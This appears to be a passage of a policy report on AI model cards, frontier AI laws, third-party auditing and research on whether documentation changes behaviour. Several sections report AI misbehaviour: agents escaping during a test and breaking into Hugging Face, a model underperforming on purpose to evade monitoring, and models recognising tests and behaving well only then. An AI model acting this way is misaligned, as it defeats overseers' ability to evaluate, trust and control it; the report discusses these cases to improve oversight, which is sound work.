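SB 53 would still have settled some of the arguments of 2025. A company covered by the law can no longer release a model and promise the report later. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for use, so it doesn't matter what the company calls the release. Access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model is exempt, and a company might claim this exemption for a public preview. That claim would be weak for a preview open to students across the country and much stronger for one limited to a few testing firms.

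OpenAI's reason for not documenting GPT-4.1 would not be valid under the law either, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by how it ranks against the company's other models. This definition is hard for outsiders to apply, since they seldom know how much computing power a company used, and the law would not cover a very capable model trained below the limit. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and each year after that.

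Google's plan for one full report per model family is harder to assess. A developer must report on a "substantially modified" version of a model, but a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which versions qualify.

A developer may black out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

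### A promise the company can rewrite

The most important change is that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. For any large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that skipped its basic report would break the law without risking this fine.

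The company also writes the rules it must follow. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The deadline appears to allow a company to change a threshold, release a model and publish the new threshold weeks later. Until then, customers would be reading the model's card alongside an outdated framework.

A justification explains why the company changed its framework, but it does not have to list what changed. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in five made afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

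The law doesn't require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes a log describing four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since the people revising a document already have both versions. A redline would be even easier to produce, but after a complete rewrite it may mark nearly every line, and readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

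OpenAI and Anthropic keep their older voluntary policies alongside the frameworks they wrote for legal compliance. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it may not violate the framework that SB 53 requires. The ban on misleading statements could still apply, but a violation would be harder to prove.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law, and both now define a frontier model and a large developer the same way. The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

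| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report on a new model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Changed framework | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
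| Incident that puts lives in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to the state in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

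New York also requires large developers to file a statement with an office in its Department of Financial Services, naming their owners and contacts, and to share the cost of running the scheme. A company that fails to file may have to pay $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

The department's power to write further rules may matter more than the higher fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the department can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York could perhaps use this power, without a new law, to require the list of changes that Zhu proposes.

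### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its transparency chapter applies to general-purpose models broadly. Under it, companies keep documentation on each model for the EU's AI Office and for businesses that build on the model, but do not have to publish it. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

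For those models, companies that have signed must maintain a safety and security framework and assess it at least every twelve months. Zhu explains that they must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. This deadline is much shorter than California's 30 days, and explaining how the framework changed requires more detail than justifying the change. But a company could probably meet the changelog requirement with the kind of general description that left a third of the changes in Zhu's study only partly announced. The AI Office at least receives every version, so its staff could compare the texts.

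The code itself sets no fines, but under the AI Act the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is far more likely to influence a launch decision than California's $1 million.

### Enforcement so far

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.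 An attack on another company's computers can be serious without meeting any of these definitions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the company broke the law. Bonta's office is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

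The public still has little information about how well SB 53 works. The state's first report on critical safety incidents is not due until 2027, and it will combine and anonymise them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, because nobody has to send the state an account of it to verify.

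New York has started preparing before its law takes effect. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and the new state office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would add independent audits and might limit companies' computing resources.

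CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states around published safety frameworks, with bills following the same model in Michigan and elsewhere. The federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A December 2025 executive order called for a national policy that would limit state rules. As of August 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it was unclear whether anyone would use the order to challenge these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

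Illinois has the only law in the country that requires an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The law was signed on July 6, 2026, and takes effect in January 2027, with annual audits starting a year later. Large developers will have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

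## Who checks that a card is true

Annual audits under the Illinois law do not start until 2028, so for now readers mostly have to trust what a developer puts in its card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted third-party audits alongside model cards because the cards depend on the developer's honesty.

An outside check can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Someone who compared the test records with the published description before Astra's launch might have spotted the wrong configuration behind its HealthBench scores.

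### Three questions for an outsider

An outsider who wants to know whether a card is true has three things to find out:

- Did the developer run the tests as described?
- Do the tests measure the risk?
- Is the released system the one that the developer tested?

An outsider needs the prompts, settings and complete transcripts to check how a developer ran a test. The published figure is not enough, because a company could run the test ten times and report only the best result, and the figure would still be technically correct.

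Judging whether a test measures the risk takes expertise more than access, since a developer can report a badly chosen test with perfect accuracy.

The released system may differ from the tested one because companies can keep training a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its filters after the tests. An outsider also has to check the safeguards, since products such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same model with different safeguards.

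### Testers, reviewers and auditors

Outside testers run their own tests on a model, ideally before release. They are well placed to find dangers the developer missed, but they can't tell whether the developer's figures are right unless they also see its records. Governments do some of this testing. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an arrangement that could give American national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Companies can decline, and the agencies cannot block a launch.

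Other outsiders review the developer's internal safety report, including passages that the public version leaves out. They see evidence a tester would not, such as the company's reasoning about its safeguards. But they start from the developer's argument, so if nobody at the company thought of a hazard, the reviewers have to think of it themselves.

A full audit covers the company's practices as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at how the company uses models internally, protects its computers and makes safety decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for this wider scope. The agents escaped during a test, so a check limited to finished products and their cards would have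 missed the conditions that made the break-in possible.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) falls between these categories. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR could therefore examine systems that customers could not yet use and that might never get a public card.

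The companies favour outside checks, within limits. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and that they can support testing of both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. But without a legal requirement, the company decides which contexts are appropriate.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

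METR has also published reviews of developers' own reports. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the risk that the model will misuse its access to an organisation's systems (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy.

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company asked everyone who reviewed the full text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

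METR judged those redactions by four criteria: their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text was material. This is valuable to ordinary readers, who can't see the redacted text but can learn whether someone who has read it thinks it would change their minds.

METR had other evidence besides the unredacted copy. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence carried over from its previous review: a version containing five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. The internal review may be the most useful item, because it can show outsiders where the company's own staff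 had doubts.

METR generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low but, according to an AI-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, disagreed with parts of the reasoning. METR was concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests, which would weaken the assessment of whether the model behaves as intended, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. If good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than Anthropic thought, the case for low risk has to rest more on other grounds, such as limits on what the model can do.

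The review came too late to affect the launch, and customers had access to the model throughout. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after it released Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated February 11 and a revised one that it received on March 3, and published both reviews on March 12. It expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revised version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions.

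METR's review of another Anthropic document, the February Risk Report, took longer still. METR (2026) published its opinion in May, covering only the section on the danger of a model automating research. The next report, the August edition, may get no external review. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was authorised to request one but had not done so.

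### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in what a reader can conclude from them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state how much confidence their report deserves.

| Level | What the auditors rely on and cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
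| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internal workings, records of how the company trained it, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Records of computing power could help auditors check a company's claims. For example, if a developer reported that it had paused a large training run, auditors could see whether the chips had been idle or busy with something else.

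AAL-1 is the lowest level on the scale, but it was the best anyone was doing when the paper appeared. An auditor at that level could honestly report that a model's safeguards work, assuming the company had supplied complete records. A buyer who saw only the words "independently audited" might think the auditor had checked that assumption.

Audits also go out of date. The paper recommends that each finding come with the conditions under which it remains valid and expire automatically when they no longer hold. A finding about a cyber filter, for instance, might expire when the company replaces the filter. Auditors would occasionally examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, in depth, conduct fresh reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

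Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or want more such assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing the market for it grow. But they also warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

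### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, which sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it gains access to systems in unintended ways.
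- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the last layer, directors hear from the auditor as well as from management.

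But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could make its promise enforceable in California by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

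The accord gave no dates. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. The last column of the table below shows some of what the accord's reported terms and these deadlines leave open.

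| Deadline | Commitment | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what standard applies, when the work must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must be in place |
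| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards will be comparable |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check it against. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but an auditor that helps write a standard would be partly checking its own work.

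Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for a team and an auditor "to monitor model safety". An assessment could take place once a year, while monitoring suggests continuous work. Neither description includes checking that a published card is accurate, or requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. A company could therefore keep its promise without giving readers more reason to believe its cards.

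Professional auditors quickly noticed the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, another auditor argued that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both work in the industry that would gain from such rules. Their point is still good, because a company that must hire an auditor by a certain date and can choose any auditor has an obvious reason to pick a cheap, quick one.

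### Money, secrecy and time

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on that company, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. The small number of clients makes this worse. A firm that specialised in leading AI developers and audited three of the six signatories might lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

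Refusing fees does not remove the dependence altogether. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and evaluations. A company that disliked a review could provide less.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. One was Joy Buolamwini, whose experience with face recognition helped to inspire model cards. The signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies, to accept no payment that depends on their findings, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

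An evaluator can be financially independent of every AI company and still be distrusted, for political reasons, by some of the people who need to rely on its findings. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The open letter's proposal to embed several organisations at each company, and let them publish their disagreements, would help.

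Secrecy limits both what auditors learn and what they can pass on. Under the letter's proposal, auditors would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Companies could remove dangerous or confidential details from a report before publication, but only within a fixed time, so that redaction could not delay bad news indefinitely. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

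Testing time is harder to negotiate. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks. Testers who have time for 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and they would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance. If customers gave the model millions of tasks a day, it would fail this way hundreds of times a day. More computing power lets testers run more tasks in the same period, but they also need time to read the results and design better tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

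### Models that recognise a test

More time and money won't help much if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's card for Astra showed that a model pushed to evade monitoring can underperform on purpose without being detected.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the other 20%, it misbehaves 5% of the time, as it would with real users. The testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, when the rate with real users was 5%. Every number in the card could be correct, and an auditor who repeated the tests would also get 1%.

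Testers can reduce this error by building scenarios from real tasks, looking for signs in the model's reasoning that it is treating the task as a possible test, or comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Usually only the developer has the records needed for that comparison, which is a strong reason to give auditors access to the company's monitoring data as well as its models.

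### Replaying the tests

In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a way for outsiders to check a developer's tests without relying entirely on an auditor. Tang argues that readers of a system card currently can't confirm that they are using the system the developer tested, or that the test transcripts are complete. The model behind a product name might change from one day to the next.

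Tang proposes that the developer first publish a hash with every version it deploys. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different code. The developer would also run the model in a way that always gives the same answer to the same input, which AI services normally don't do. An outsider could then send the service a prompt from the card and see whether the answer matched.

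Next, the developer would run the card's tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed record of which software ran. That record would include the complete transcripts, so the developer could not delete a bad answer undetected. The developer could still run a test ten times in private and present a signed record of only the best attempt. Requiring developers to register each test before running it would make this much harder.

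Finally, the developer would place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. For example, it could be released once publicly available models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and replay the tests. Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model.

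A company would have serious security objections. The weights are among its most valuable property, and a copy in escrow gives thieves another target. Full transcripts of tests on biological weapons might contain dangerous instructions, so the public could see only their hashes until much later, if at all. Tang also takes the risk of release seriously, and wrote the proposal after helping SpaceX's AI business publish a recommendation engine whose running weights could have helped fraudsters.

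Safeguards complicate the scheme. A hash of the weights alone would be identical for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the hash would also need to cover the filters and hidden instructions. But companies have to change filters quickly when attackers find a way around them, and after each change the hash would no longer match the card. The developer could publish separate hashes for the model and its safeguards, with a dated list of changes to each.

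Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing power than running the model, so computing power is a weaker objection to ordinary replays. Outsiders could also replay only a sample of the transcripts. If a developer had altered 2% of them, replaying 150 chosen at random would expose at least one altered transcript about 95% of the time. But even a perfect replay can't establish that a test measures the right danger, and a model that recognised the test the first time would presumably recognise it again.

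## Whether documentation changes what people and companies do

A model card can be accurate without changing what anyone does. Researchers have tested whether documentation affects what developers, readers and companies do, but most of the studies are small and most predate today's models.

### Reminding developers while they work

Hugging Face calls the description of every model on its site a "model card" and offers lessons on writing one. The label alone seems to have little effect on what people write. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined 132 model descriptions and found that only one of the 50 from Hugging Face discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as GitHub descriptions whose writers never mentioned model cards.

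The researchers suspected that developers treated model cards as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool that shows the card's sections beside the code as developers work. Hovering over a heading brings up a description of what belongs there and links to good examples. DocML warns developers if they export a card with empty sections. It also links sections to the code they describe, which helps developers find the text to update when they change the code.

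Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part in a remote experiment lasting about an hour, eight using DocML and eight using an ordinary programming notebook. Everyone received the same code and an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. They improved the documentation for one model, then built another and updated the card.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race and ethnicity, while none of the eight in the other group did. But a technical fault kept DocML from one of those three until the end of the second task. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the tool had no effect and three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group one time in ten. Excluding the participant who had the fault raises this to one time in five.

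DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each group could have fixed 24 errors (three for each of eight people), but the DocML group fixed nine and the other group ten. The tool's clearest benefit was consistency between the card and the notes in the code. In the first task, six of the eight people with DocML kept the two consistent, while six of the eight without it did not.

This experiment can't show how well reminders would work in ordinary use. Bhat and colleagues had just told all the participants about model cards, which probably narrowed the difference between the two groups. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task, and just five of the sixteen had used such notebooks professionally.

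A more basic limit is that the researchers compared documents and working habits, not models. A developer who writes down that a model uses race improves the model card but doesn't change the model. Someone still has to remove race from the model or check how it affects the results.

### Ethical problems that never reach the card

Developers may also think of a problem but leave it out of the documentation. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024, extending their 2022 paper) interviewed eight people as they filled in model cards for imaginary systems. Some participants designed a system to help a bank decide on loans, and others designed one to help a university choose students. They found evidence that participants had recorded only some of the ethical issues they had considered.

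Every participant used a model card, so the study can't show whether the card or the conversation with an interviewer prompted their reflections. The system was also imaginary, with no launch date and no manager waiting for it, so developers of a real one might well leave out more.

Winecoff and Bogen gathered several reasons for such omissions from this and other studies. Some developers feel unqualified to guess how others will use a model. Some worry that listing ethical concerns would give readers a false sense of security, and others may want to avoid personal responsibility. A company might also fear legal trouble or bad publicity if a written concern got out. That fear could affect its internal record as much as the public card. Reviewers can partly address this problem by asking the team in person what it considered and left out.

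Participants in the study by Nunes and colleagues hesitated to let the model make decisions alone. They tended to rely on someone outside the design team to mediate between the system and the people it affected. A loan officer in that role could catch some bad decisions, but would be less likely to catch those the developer foresaw but didn't document.

Developers who recognise a problem also need the authority to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of data labelling in which workers understood that social identities are complex. The workers' organisation still recorded race as mutually exclusive categories, because business demands largely determined how it documented data.

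### IBM's three-month trial

For *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), IBM researchers Piorkowski, Richards and Hind worked for three months with a healthcare AI organisation that was trying out FactSheets, records that IBM adapts to different readers. They interviewed 16 people involved with four models, including people who ran the process, people who supplied facts and people who read the results.

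The team fitted the method into its existing work without formal training in designing for users. Readers in several roles rated the FactSheets highly. People most valued having one central document that pointed to further details, because facts had previously been scattered across different tools or never written down. Each FactSheet took 6 to 24 hours of work.

That is not much time for a model that could affect patients, but it would add up at a large company. If each of Microsoft's nearly 2,500 yearly reviews of generative AI needed a record like this, the records would take 15,000 to 60,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 8 to 33 full-time employees.

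The trial by Piorkowski and colleagues is good evidence that a working team can produce FactSheets its colleagues find useful. It is weaker evidence that the method works better than others, because there was no comparison team and all three researchers had helped design the method. The trial also measured readers' opinions of the documents. To find out whether FactSheets make models safer, the researchers would have needed to count how often readers stopped, restricted or retrained a model because of something in a FactSheet.

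These studies of writers all predate current models, and it is hard to say how well they apply. In the DocML experiment, one person could understand all the code, but the facts about a leading general-purpose model are spread across many teams. Those teams have a greater need for a shared record, and it matters less whether writing it prompts any one person to reflect.

AI can now write much of a model card. A company that lets it draft even the ethics section will probably get a fuller document, but its staff may skip the thinking that the section was supposed to prompt.

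### What readers take from a card

A model card that is clear to its writer can still confuse other readers. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to think aloud as they read different versions of standard and interactive cards. An interactive card lets readers explore the documentation and try the model. Someone choosing a toxicity classifier, for example, could type in a sarcastic comment and see how the classifier scored it.

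Winecoff and Bogen report that many of the non-technical readers could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. Someone who doesn't know what a model is for can't judge which uses are out of scope. One participant said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if something took a lot of effort to find. Most people can read about 160 words in 40 seconds, which is 0.5% of an average system card from a leading developer.

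Winecoff and Bogen conclude from this study and two others that interactive documentation can significantly improve understanding, particularly for non-technical readers, though a badly organised version can overwhelm them. Trying a model can also create false confidence. If a classifier is wrong one time in 20, someone who tests it on ten comments has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. Interactive cards therefore need to keep the full test results visible. Crisan and colleagues grouped what people said into themes such as trust and guidance, but did not observe anyone making a real decision about using a model.

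A 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd came closer to testing what readers would do. As Winecoff and Bogen describe it, 23 practitioners received a scenario and a dataset, and some also received documentation about the data. Those with documentation were more likely to raise ethical issues without prompting, though the others often recognised the issues once the researcher pressed them. People in both groups had difficulty working out what to do about the problems.

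For an ethics board, this suggests that a persistent questioner can serve some of the same purposes as a document, and that neither is enough to get a problem fixed. Many practitioners seem to know this already. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often skim documentation, then arrange a meeting to ask about it. That works well when the developer is a colleague, but a deployer that has bought or downloaded another company's model may have nobody to ask.

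Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that each group of people who read public reports needs the information relevant to its own decisions. IBM's researchers made the same argument about FactSheets. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their article does not test this idea, but the idea fits the finding that readers lost patience with cards that were hard to search. It would be easy to test by asking readers what they would decide before and after seeing a card.

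### Adding cards and counting downloads

Liang and colleagues measured whether detailed model cards affect downloads. In November 2022, one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The team compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change.

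This method is called difference in differences:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for models without them)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models, such as a week of low activity. The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in downloads with new cards | Change without new cards |
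|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models. The new cards had almost no effect on downloads in the first batch and apparently a large one in the second, where the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 10.6% to 47.5%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models should have accounted for any general drop in downloads. The small sample, which the researchers also mention, is a better explanation. In a batch of 16, a few models that became popular for other reasons could produce a large average increase.

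Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely, because download counts don't measure how people use them. Suppose 1,000 people use a model, and 100 of them use it for something it does badly. If a new card increases the number of users by 29%, to 1,290, the share who misuse the model would have to fall from 10% to about 7.8% to keep the number of misusers from growing.

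A good warning might reduce downloads, because people with unsuitable projects would choose something else. Judged by downloads, a card with such a warning could look less successful than one that worked as an advertisement. The models presumably stayed the same, since each card took about 40 minutes to write, which leaves little time to run new tests and even less to fix any problems found. A more useful experiment would survey a random sample of users about what they were doing with the model, then count the uses that the card ruled out.

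### Companies that outsiders named

The best evidence of companies changing their products comes from tests by outside researchers. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified faces as male or female. They used a set of photographs that was more balanced by gender and skin type than earlier sets. They sent the companies their findings privately in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

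That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
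| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies narrowed the gap and lowered their overall error rates. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women, but that rate also fell the most.

According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the study "does not prove" that the original audit caused the companies to respond. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The named companies might also have already been working on new versions.

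Even so, the audit likely had a substantial effect. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors together also gave each of them a reason not to be the last to improve.

The first audit took place before Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. It used disaggregated evaluation (measuring errors separately for each group), which later became the main purpose of the cards. The audit therefore supports measuring errors by group and publishing the results, but it provides little evidence for leaving companies to write up the results themselves.

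IBM, for example, ran its own version of the test on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. The figures differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Both could be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have seen about five times as many errors as IBM reported.

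Public audits may lead companies to fix only what outsiders test. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, a task on which outsiders had publicly audited both companies. The paper's conclusion is tentative, but someone who saw only the improved results might have assumed that the companies' other face analysis tools were equally fair.

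A hurried fix can also cause new harm. To make its software more accurate, IBM built a face recognition dataset from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing website, whose users had not agreed to this use. An outside test of error rates would not have revealed this, but an internal reviewer who saw the plan could have asked where the photographs were coming from. This is a good argument for having both kinds of check.

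Twitter's own tests also contributed to its decision to stop using its photo-cropping software for most image previews. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), independent researchers and Twitter's in-house team both confirmed that the software was more likely to highlight white faces when it chose which part of a picture to show. Twitter acknowledged the problem, but because outsiders had found the same bias, nobody can tell whether the in-house findings alone would have led to the change.

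*Can AI be Auditable?* also notes that most audits are internal and not always known to the public. The evidence may therefore be skewed toward public embarrassments, which lead to press coverage and product announcements, because faults that teams quietly fix after an internal review leave almost no public record.

### Whether a card has changed a board's decision

None of these studies compared the decisions of a board that had a model card with those of a board that did not. The 21 empirical studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed examined practitioners in a lab, practitioners at work or published documents. They help explain why documentation succeeds or fails as a document, but they offer little evidence on whether it stops a dangerous release.

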